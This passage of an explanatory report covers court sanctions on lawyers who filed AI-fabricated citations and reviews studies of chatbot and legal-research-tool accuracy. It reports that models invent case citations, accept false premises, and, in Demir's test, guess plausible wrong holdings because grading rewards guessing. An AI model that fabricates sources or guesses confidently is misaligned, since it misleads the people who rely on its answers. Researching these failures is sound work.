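Lying about AI use has the clearest effect on how severe the sanction is. Lawyers lied in *Mata*, in both six-month suspensions, in the Ohio case and in *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, November 2023), one of the earliest American suspensions. According to Vaquill, the lawyer in *Crabill* found the fake cases before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), another federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500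 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been "more forthcoming".

Denying AI use does not prevent discipline, because regulators don't need to prove where a false citation came from. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the State Bar of California suspended Sepideh Ardestani for a year, with all but 30 days stayed, over a motion containing errors that Ardestani said AI had not caused.

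Prompt correction often avoids a penalty. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon law firm that quickly acknowledged two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the judge. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in San Jose declined to punish a lawyer who had promptly corrected a brief with an allegedly invented citation. The judge did sanction the lawyer and client for canceling a deposition at the last minute.

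A correction has to be complete. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup, and it led to a payment of $110,204, the largest by American lawyers in Vaquill's count. Admitting an error also doesn't guarantee that a judge will drop the matter. In a 2026 patent case in the District of Delaware, a lawyer told the court about AI errors in a joint brief, and the judge still ordered the lawyer to explain in writing why the court should not impose sanctions.

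Judges are much less patient with repeated violations. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from a case after three filings with false citations or holdings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A judge in Dayton, Ohio, held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline over "repeated violations", as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026). In the New York case of *LeTennier*, a lawyer told an appeals court that 90% of the citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that many of the fake citations came after the lawyer was alerted to the problem, and that the court imposed a $5,000 penalty for the AI misconduct.

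Harm is a less consistent factor. A New York federal judge ended a client's case as a sanction for the lawyer's AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. But a lawyer can be suspended even when the client wins. The asylum seekers in *Lnu* had won their appeal seven months before the court suspended their lawyers.

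The large payments mostly compensate opponents for their time. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a lawyer in Alabama had to pay more than $55,000 for the hours opposing counsel spent on AI fabrications. The judge also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. A wrong answer on a forum doesn't lead to this kind of payment, because no opposing lawyer has to respond to it.

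Lawyers who sign a document cannot escape responsibility by showing that someone else wrote it. *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that four lawyers in a Kansas patent case paid a total of $12,000 after signing papers with fake citations. But judges do consider each lawyer's role. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, who was local counsel (a lawyer who files in a court on behalf of colleagues from elsewhere), had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

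A Pennsylvania judge also treated two lawyers differently in January 2026, although both had signed an earlier brief in the case (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2026). One had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service, and the other had to share a new firm policy on AI with a group of Philadelphia lawyers (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

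Even with these patterns, the sanction depends heavily on the judge. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge found AI-invented citations in both sides' briefs in a fee dispute. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years. A month earlier, a Maine judge ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course and write office procedures, but imposed no fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The Fourth Circuit (2026) publicly admonished a lawyer whose brief appeared to cite nonexistent opinions.

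In one bankruptcy appeal, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, issued only a reminder to "exercise care and diligence." A dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of bad citations in the brief and wanted sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. In May 2026, an Indiana judge cited Seventh Circuit guidance when imposing a $2,000 sanction on a lawyer, less than the $7,500 a magistrate judge had recommended (Konnath 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*).

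### Which rules the lawyers broke

Most of these decisions rest on rules about court proceedings, which do not reach a public legal forum.

| Rule | What it requires | Where a court or board found a breach | Could it cover a forum answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | Reasonable inquiry before signing a court paper | The Kansas patent case | No |
| Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 28 | Authorities to support each contention in a brief | *Lnu* | No |
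| Conduct rule 3.1 | No claims or defenses without a basis in law | *Lnu*; Wilson | No |
| Conduct rule 3.3 | Truthfulness to a court | *Lnu* | No |
| Conduct rule 3.4(c) | Obeying a court's orders and rules | Wilson | No |
| Conduct rules 1.1 and 1.3 | Competence and diligence | *Lnu* | Yes, if the asker is a client; possibly otherwise in California |

The competence finding in *Lnu* is the most useful one for judging forum answers. The Ninth Circuit interpreted California's rules to require a lawyer to read a case and reason about whether it supports the point, beyond confirming that it exists and is roughly on the subject. A California lawyer who gives a forum user tailored advice may acquire a client by doing so, and should expect a disciplinary authority to apply a similar standard.

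The court's emphasis on the signature is less relevant to forum answers, because no court rule treats a lawyer's name beside an answer as certifying that the lawyer reviewed it.

### What the record leaves out

General searches found no sanction or discipline over an AI-drafted forum answer, blog post or letter to a client. The searches were not exhaustive, and Charlotin's database would not include such cases because it covers only decisions that discuss AI material put before a court or tribunal. Some disciplinary cases also end in private warnings. A forum case may therefore have gone unnoticed, but if such cases were common, the legal press would probably have reported at least one by now.

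Kumar's email is the closest example. The tribunal held its false citations against him even though the email was an informal message, not a pleading. But he sent it to a regulator that was already investigating him and had good reason to look up the cases.

Court filings routinely get that kind of scrutiny. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the plaintiffs filed a brief with invented citations on January 22, 2026, and their opponents identified the problem in a reply brief on January 27. If the lawyer in the sidewalk example had put the three-year deadline in a court brief, the city's lawyers would almost certainly have pointed out the shorter one, because they are paid to look for such errors and have the right databases. But the government's lawyers in *Lnu* did not report two cases that a search would have shown to be fake.

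Nobody on a forum is responsible for checking answers for errors. The person who asked usually can't tell that an answer is wrong. Other lawyers may notice, but they are more likely to post a better answer than to file a complaint, and they can't see whether the mistake came from a chatbot. If the answer gives a deadline without citing anything, there is also no fake case to find.

Sanctions also give disciplinary authorities evidence to start from. Wilson's regulators had a federal court's findings and an admission at a hearing. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer, and referred the matter to the bar. But a complaint about a forum answer would come from a member of the public with a screenshot. The authority would have to establish for itself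 that the answer was wrong, how the lawyer wrote it, and whether any conduct rule protected someone who was not a client.

For these reasons, the lack of forum cases is weak evidence of how many AI-drafted answers are wrong. It is better evidence that any one of them is currently unlikely to lead to discipline.

The record cannot provide an error rate for court filings either, because nobody counts the AI-assisted briefs that were correct or unchallenged. The 361 entries for American lawyers in 2026 would be an alarming share of 10,000 AI-assisted briefs but a negligible share of several million. The record may also exaggerate how often lawyers lie about AI, because a lawyer who withdraws a bad citation before anyone notices may never appear in a decision, while one who denies everything gives the judge a reason to describe the conduct at length.

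Delays may also have kept some forum cases from coming to light. Disciplinary authorities took more than a year to suspend Jisuh Lee and about a year and a half to suspend Wilson, even though a judge had spotted or confirmed the fake citations early in both cases. A complaint about the sidewalk answer could take much longer to begin, because someone who believes the posted deadline may not speak to a lawyer until early 2029.

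## How accurate general-purpose chatbots are on legal questions

An unchecked AI-drafted forum answer is only as accurate as the chatbot that wrote it. Test results on chatbots' legal accuracy seem to conflict, largely because the tests use different questions and scoring methods. For example, law professors often prefer a chatbot's answer to a colleague's, yet chatbots still cite nonexistent cases. Most of the tests also use tidier questions than people post on public legal forums.

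### Early tests on federal cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, found that chatbots hallucinated on between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases, according to the summary in Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). In a later test, legal research tools with retrieval had lower hallucination rates, from 17% to 33%.

In one of Dahl's tasks, a model had to state a case's main holding from its citation and year. The researchers collected two answers and counted a hallucination if they were inconsistent, so a model that made the same mistake twice passed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) later checked 300 of these answers by hand in Westlaw. The sample was deliberately weighted toward answers that had passed the original test, which made up 115 of the 300. Only 42 of the 300 were right,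 so at least 73 of the 115 that passed were wrong.

The 2024 figures probably overstate how often a chatbot gets a common forum question wrong. People on forums ask questions such as how long they have to sue or whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and few ask what a particular federal decision held. Training text covers those common questions far more thoroughly than it covers an ordinary federal case.

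The results from 2024 models are also old. In October 2026, Demir gave newer models a case's citation and five possible holdings. The strongest picked the correct holding about 75% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Choosing from a list is easier than writing out a holding, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but current models clearly reproduce much more case law than the 2024 models did.

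### Invented citations in eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested the common expectation that better models would stop inventing cases. They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They wrote the prompts by working backward from real court filings that contained invented citations.

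The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. A citation failed if the case did not exist, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name.

| Model | Share of citations that failed | Chance of at least one failure in ten citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 94% |
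| GPT-4o, best mid-2024 version | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the failure rates, assuming that each citation fails independently. Failures probably cluster in certain documents, so the true chances are likely to be lower.

The rise in failure rate from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is too large to be a likely result of chance. Citing more obscure cases doesn't by itself explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases of all the models and had the lowest failure rate. The median case it cited had as few as 105 citations from other sources, while the typical case cited by GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmarks, had more than 500.

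GPT-5.1 still invents far fewer cases than GPT-3.5 did. But the test did not count real cases cited for the wrong point.

### Comparisons with professors and students

The most favorable evidence for chatbots comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a blind comparison with law professors. Sixteen contracts professors from 14 American law schools wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about what a case or code section says, and others were about doctrine, policy or a short hypothetical.

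Each professor wrote short answers to some of the questions. Google's general-purpose chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also answered them, as did Google's NotebookLM, which could consult the professors' casebook. From each of 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, the professors then chose the one they would rather give a student.

Law professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons without the casebook, and NotebookLM won 74.8% with it. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

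The AI answers may have won partly on style. The researchers matched the AI and human answers in length and structure, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, but longer answers still tended to win. When Salinas and colleagues predicted the results from length, clarity and other features of the writing, the AI answers won more often than predicted, which suggests that the professors also preferred the content of the AI answers.

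The professors compared answers in August 2025, so to rank newer models, the researchers used another AI model as the judge, after checking that it agreed with the majority of professors about as well as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the professors. AI judges do not always match people this well. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 between AI judges' scores and human annotators' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

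Models had a smaller advantage in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which compared eight models with 42 students on essays from the Thai bar exam. Examiners graded the essays without knowing which came from models. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the students 12.0, both below the usual pass mark of 15. The two best models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 20, one point below the best student, but five of the eight models scored no higher than the median student.

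### How a chatbot can beat professors and still invent cases

A chatbot could give a better answer than a professor to 75 out of 100 questions and still include an invented case in five of its 100 answers. A preference test measures which answer is better, and the worse one may be hurried or vague, while a citation test measures whether particular statements are true, however good the rest of the answer is.

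The tasks also differ. First-year contract law is similar across the United States, and many textbooks and study guides explain it. The drafting tasks in the citation study required models to produce long strings of names and numbers, where one wrong digit can point to a different case.

A forum answer resembles both tasks. It has to explain the law clearly in a few paragraphs, which chatbots do well, but its value may depend on one exact detail, such as the 90-day deadline for serving a notice of claim on New York City. An answer with the wrong deadline could still win a comparison on clarity and tone, unless the evaluator knew the right one.

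The professors' results show that unaided lawyers make mistakes too. A divorce lawyer who answers an immigration question from memory might do worse than a chatbot. But at the 3.5% rate, a lawyer who published 300 answers a year would still mislead readers about ten times, and the rate on forum questions could well be higher.

### Relevant answers that are wrong

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 expert-reviewed questions. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% (Command R) to 90.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). On the 737 written questions, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.451 out of 1.

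That score mostly measures how closely the facts in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, so it does not mean that GPT-5.4 was right 45% of the time. If the reference makes four points, and a model covers three of them and adds three other correct points, the factual part of its score is only 0.6. When legal experts reviewed a sample of answers from all 15 models, they rated 41.8% useful to a practicing lawyer, while the AI grader had rated only 8.8% useful.

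The results for citations are easier to interpret. In a subset of 350 questions, the models cited numbered laws 5,140 times. Of these citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to a real law that did not support the statement, and 1.6% were to laws that did not exist. The most common error was the same kind as citing section 214 in the sidewalk example.

GPT-5.4 cited the correct law 90.3% of the time, while the weakest model did so 23.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, which could have inflated its own score. The human reviewers found no sign of this, and GPT-5.4 graded its own answers more harshly than most others.

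Wrong answers usually looked as relevant as right ones. All 15 models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for how directly they addressed the question, and this score had almost no correlation (0.08) with correctness. Similarly, in the European Court of Human Rights study, the quality of a model's reasoning gave almost no indication of whether it had predicted the court's decision correctly. A lawyer who reads a draft and finds it sensible has therefore learned little about whether it is right.

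Agreement between chatbots is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. When several models missed the same multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

Models were worst at exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent statute applies, so they may also get deadlines wrong. They have probably trained on much more text about American law than about Colombian law, so they should make fewer errors on American questions. That advantage may be small for questions about a city ordinance or a recently amended filing rule.

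### Guessing when the right answer is missing

Demir tested whether models say so when they cannot find the governing law, as a careful lawyer would. Each of 5,314 questions contained a passage from an American court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose the holding for which the court had cited it. Every question included "none of these" as a sixth option. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer.

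| Model | Correct on the original five-option questions | Picked a wrong holding when the right one was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% |

Five of the six models guessed more than half the time, and the more accurate models were not reliably more cautious. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 was more accurate than GLM 5.3 Flash on the original questions but guessed more often when the right holding was missing.

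Demir links this habit to the way developers train and grade models. On a five-option test that gives no credit for "I don't know," a blind guess earns a point one time in five, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

Demir tested mostly cheaper models, ran them on low reasoning settings, and let them reply only by naming an option. A chatbot that can write freely may add a caveat such as "this may depend on who owns the property." None of the tests described here covers the strongest models available in late 2026, which may guess less. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot might give the three-year deadline in the sidewalk example because it cannot reproduce the actual rule and substitutes the closest plausible one.

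### Why forum questions are harder

Most legal tests use questions for which someone with legal training has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and identified the legal issue. That preparation is a large part of what clients pay lawyers to do. Lou and Shin argue that these tests show how well a model reasons under the best conditions.

In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, federal judges and court clerks reported that people without lawyers often leave out important facts and bury others in a long narrative. In an experiment with a mock online court, laypeople and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts, and retired judges rated the laypeople's claims lower overall.

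A chatbot can identify the wrong law when a layperson misnames it. For *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 questions inspired by real posts on Reddit's UK legal advice forum and collected answers from ChatGPT-4o and lawyers. In one question, a driver's child wrote that the driver had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law." ChatGPT accepted that name and described an offense of obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably concerned section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of traffic orders for particular roads.

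An answer can do more harm when it accepts a false premise. Another person said the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT treated the refusal as correct and advised the person to comply. The lawyer questioned whether the council was entitled to refuse, replying that a fence within certain height limits needs no permission and that the rules do not usually restrict its material or color, although they may in places such as conservation areas. The researchers did not score the answers for accuracy, so the lawyer could have been wrong.

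Missing facts are a problem for anyone answering a legal question, but a lawyer is more likely to notice that they are missing. Someone who asks about a fall on a New York sidewalk may not mention who lives in the adjoining house, because they don't know it matters. A good chatbot might ask, or explain how the answer depends on it. Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer questions that had no proper answer.

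The question may also not name the state. People who post on a forum that sorts questions by state have little reason to repeat it in the text. If a lawyer copies only the text into a chatbot, the draft may apply another state's deadline or a general rule that no state follows exactly.

Lou and Shin also tested three OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They added typing errors to some questions and irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery to others. Accuracy generally fell, though unevenly. This is weak evidence about current chatbots because the models were small and older, and people on legal forums rarely describe scenery. Irrelevant details that sound legal, such as an argument with the city's repair crew, could be more distracting.

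A lawyer can avoid some of these problems by rewriting the question before giving it to a chatbot. For example, "What deadlines apply to an injury claim against New York City over a sidewalk defect?" is much closer to the questions that models answer well. But a lawyer can write that question only if they already suspect that claims against the city follow different rules from other injury claims. Lawyers answering in an unfamiliar field are less likely to suspect this, even though they are the ones more likely to need the chatbot.

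### How readers react to chatbot advice

Schneiders and colleagues, who supplied the fence example, wanted to know whether ordinary readers would trust a chatbot's advice. They showed the answers to 288 people in the United Kingdom across three experiments. In the first, 100 people rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Half knew whether a lawyer or a chatbot had written it.

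| What readers knew | Average rating, ChatGPT-4o | Average rating, lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who wrote the answer | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Told who wrote the answer | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Readers who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. A second experiment with 78 new participants had a similar result, with averages of 7.08 and 6.82. When readers knew the source, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

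In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell lawyers' answers from chatbot answers. Given one of each, they would rate the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Readers can therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to protect themselves.

The preference is small, at most about half a point on the nine-point scale, and its cause is unclear. The chatbot's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to 170, but used more complex language. The researchers suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, and that lawyers tend to hedge while chatbot answers sound confident. Only three lawyers wrote answers, all unpaid, and one was a member of the research team. Other lawyers might have written more persuasive answers.

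The experiments did not test chatbot text under a lawyer's name, because every label was accurate, but the ratings suggest that this combination could be especially persuasive. Lawyers' answers averaged 0.56 points higher among readers who knew a lawyer had written them, while knowing the source was associated with a rise of only 0.19 points for the chatbot's answers. These were different groups of readers, and the evidence that labels affected the two kinds of answer differently is weak. If the pattern holds, a lawyer who posts an unread draft adds credibility to text that readers were already inclined to follow.

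In an earlier survey that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45% of participants said they would be likely to ask a chatbot for legal advice in the future. Someone who posts on a lawyers' forum may well want a person to tell them whether a chatbot's answer was right.

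## Legal research tools compared with chatbots, and how to check an answer

A lawyer who wants a more reliable draft can use a legal research tool instead of a general-purpose chatbot. The American Bar Association's ethics committee accepted in Formal Opinion 512 that a tool built for legal practice may need less checking. The evidence supports less checking for invented cases, which are less common in these tools' output, but not for the error in the sidewalk example, where the statute is real but does not govern the claim.

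### How a research tool builds an answer

The system first turns the lawyer's question into a search. Some systems match keywords, while others convert the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and look for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. The search picks a handful of cases, statutes or articles out of millions. The language model then writes an answer from the question and text from those documents, with links to the sources.

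Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*, and they also found errors at every step. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated concept. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it described a real case that another judge had decided. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and a plaintiff named William Luther.

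A search can find the right subject but return law that doesn't apply. When asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI cited a case about tax court deadlines. The model can also misstate the contents of a relevant document. Westlaw's AI tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers*, for the opposite of what the Court had held.

In the sidewalk example, the search might return section 214 and some suits against private owners but miss the General Municipal Law. If the question named the city as the defendant, a good tool would probably find the shorter deadlines. Even then, the model could get the answer wrong, because its training data contains far more text about the general rule than about the exception. Magesh and colleagues warn that in that situation a model may follow its training instead of the documents it retrieved.

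### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of these products. They preregistered it on March 22, 2024, filing their questions publicly before running them, so they could not later keep only the questions that made the tools look bad.

Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular place or time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

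The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted two kinds of hallucination. An incorrect answer contains a false statement. A misgrounded answer is correct but cites a source that does not support it. For example, an answer might correctly describe the right to same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They classed answers as incomplete if they were refusals or if they were correct but lacked citations for their key points. A fourth reviewer regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

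| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to the study's chart, reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal products did better, but the comparison favored them because the researchers gave GPT-4 no way to look things up and told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Today's chatbots can usually search the web.

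Ask Practical Law AI's frequent failure to answer helped keep its hallucination rate down. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often found nothing relevant. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. By that measure, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as a hallucination. Westlaw more often retrieved useful documents but misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, while poor searching contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's.

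### What the vendors objected to

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It also quoted a company executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the claim was about the untested product. The researchers had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company gave them access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

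Thomson Reuters next objected that some of the questions were of types its customers rarely or never ask. It had measured accuracy of about 90% in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, for *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the researchers had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate.

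The objection about the questions is partly right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and did not present their figures as the error rate in everyday use. But the tools also hallucinated often on the general research questions, so unusual questions explain only part of the result. Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions that depended on place or time, and forum questions nearly always depend on a particular state's current law.

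The companies also disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis said in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations, meaning the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues replied that a tool could keep that promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

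Both companies have changed their products since. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for that reason.

### Tests since 2024

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has the results most directly relevant to questions of state law. It tested Westlaw and Lexis features that survey the law of all 50 states on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's feature was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

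The two products made opposite mistakes. Westlaw's feature found 91% of the existing provisions but also reported 596 that were not in the answer key. For example, it answered that Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing provisions on food stamps and child support that give the state no such power. Lexis's feature found only 29% of the provisions. On a set of 24 questions, 12 of its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer using such a tool should therefore ask about one state at a time.

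These scores are probably a little too low. The answer key came from US Department of Labor lawyers, who missed at least 135 provisions that a research system built at Stanford found. Westlaw's feature also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background from the questions. But when they checked 47 of the provisions that Westlaw's feature had apparently made up, only five were real.

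In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems built by researchers, none of them commercial. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models and answered questions about European data protection law or Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. Most of the flawed answers contained only one such claim, which makes the error easy to overlook.

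The rate of unsupported claims depended on the search method as well as the model. On data protection law, GPT-5 produced an unsupported claim in 20% of answers with one search method and 36% with the other. Small differences deserve little weight because, for some systems, the share of answers that contradicted the evidence was higher than the share with any unsupported claim, which should be impossible under the paper's definitions.

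Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) gives weaker evidence that legal tools beat chatbots. It compared ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers doing research by hand. Each answered 200 questions on US law. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other. Alexi reports that its product scored 80% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers, and was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law (statutes, cases and regulations).

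The market leaders were absent from Vals AI's legal research benchmark, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal products perform as a group, which makes it more striking that ChatGPT kept up with them.

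These tests all grade a tool's output, but a lawyer's readers see what the lawyer posts after using it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that with a randomized trial. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email or a legal memo, with two done without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Work done with Vincent AI contained fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, reports in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that it also contained fewer than work done without AI.

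*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a less favorable result for NotebookLM, the Google product whose answers contracts professors usually preferred to their colleagues'. At a public defenders' office, experienced defenders asked it 100 questions, with a small set of relevant briefs available to it, and found problems in 66% of the answers, including incorrect references and a failure to deal with legal nuance. The defenders were looking for work they could use in a case, which is a harder standard to meet than being better than another answer.

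### Whether a legal tool needs less checking

A legal research tool saves a lawyer work when its answer links to the full text of a case or statute, because the lawyer can open the link and see at once that the source exists. The student trial also suggests that these tools lead to fewer invented citations in finished work.

The other errors need as much attention as they would in a chatbot's draft, and they may be harder to notice because a real citation makes a wrong answer look researched. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The defender said such a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case that does not say what the answer claims.

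The companies that sell these tools tell lawyers to check everything. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) argued that the duty to verify a citation is the same whatever its source. This advice is correct because lawyers can't tell from an answer's appearance whether it contains errors, though it also suits the companies by leaving the responsibility with the lawyer.

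Magesh and colleagues argue that a lawyer who verifies every statement by hand loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Dahn replies that the tool still gives lawyers an overview, shows them related issues they might have missed and leads them to the right sources sooner. This is convincing for a lawyer who was going to read the sources anyway, but it doesn't help one who wants to post 20 answers in an evening.

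Some lawyers don't check answers even when they use these tools. Demir reports that in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author had admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### What a full check involves

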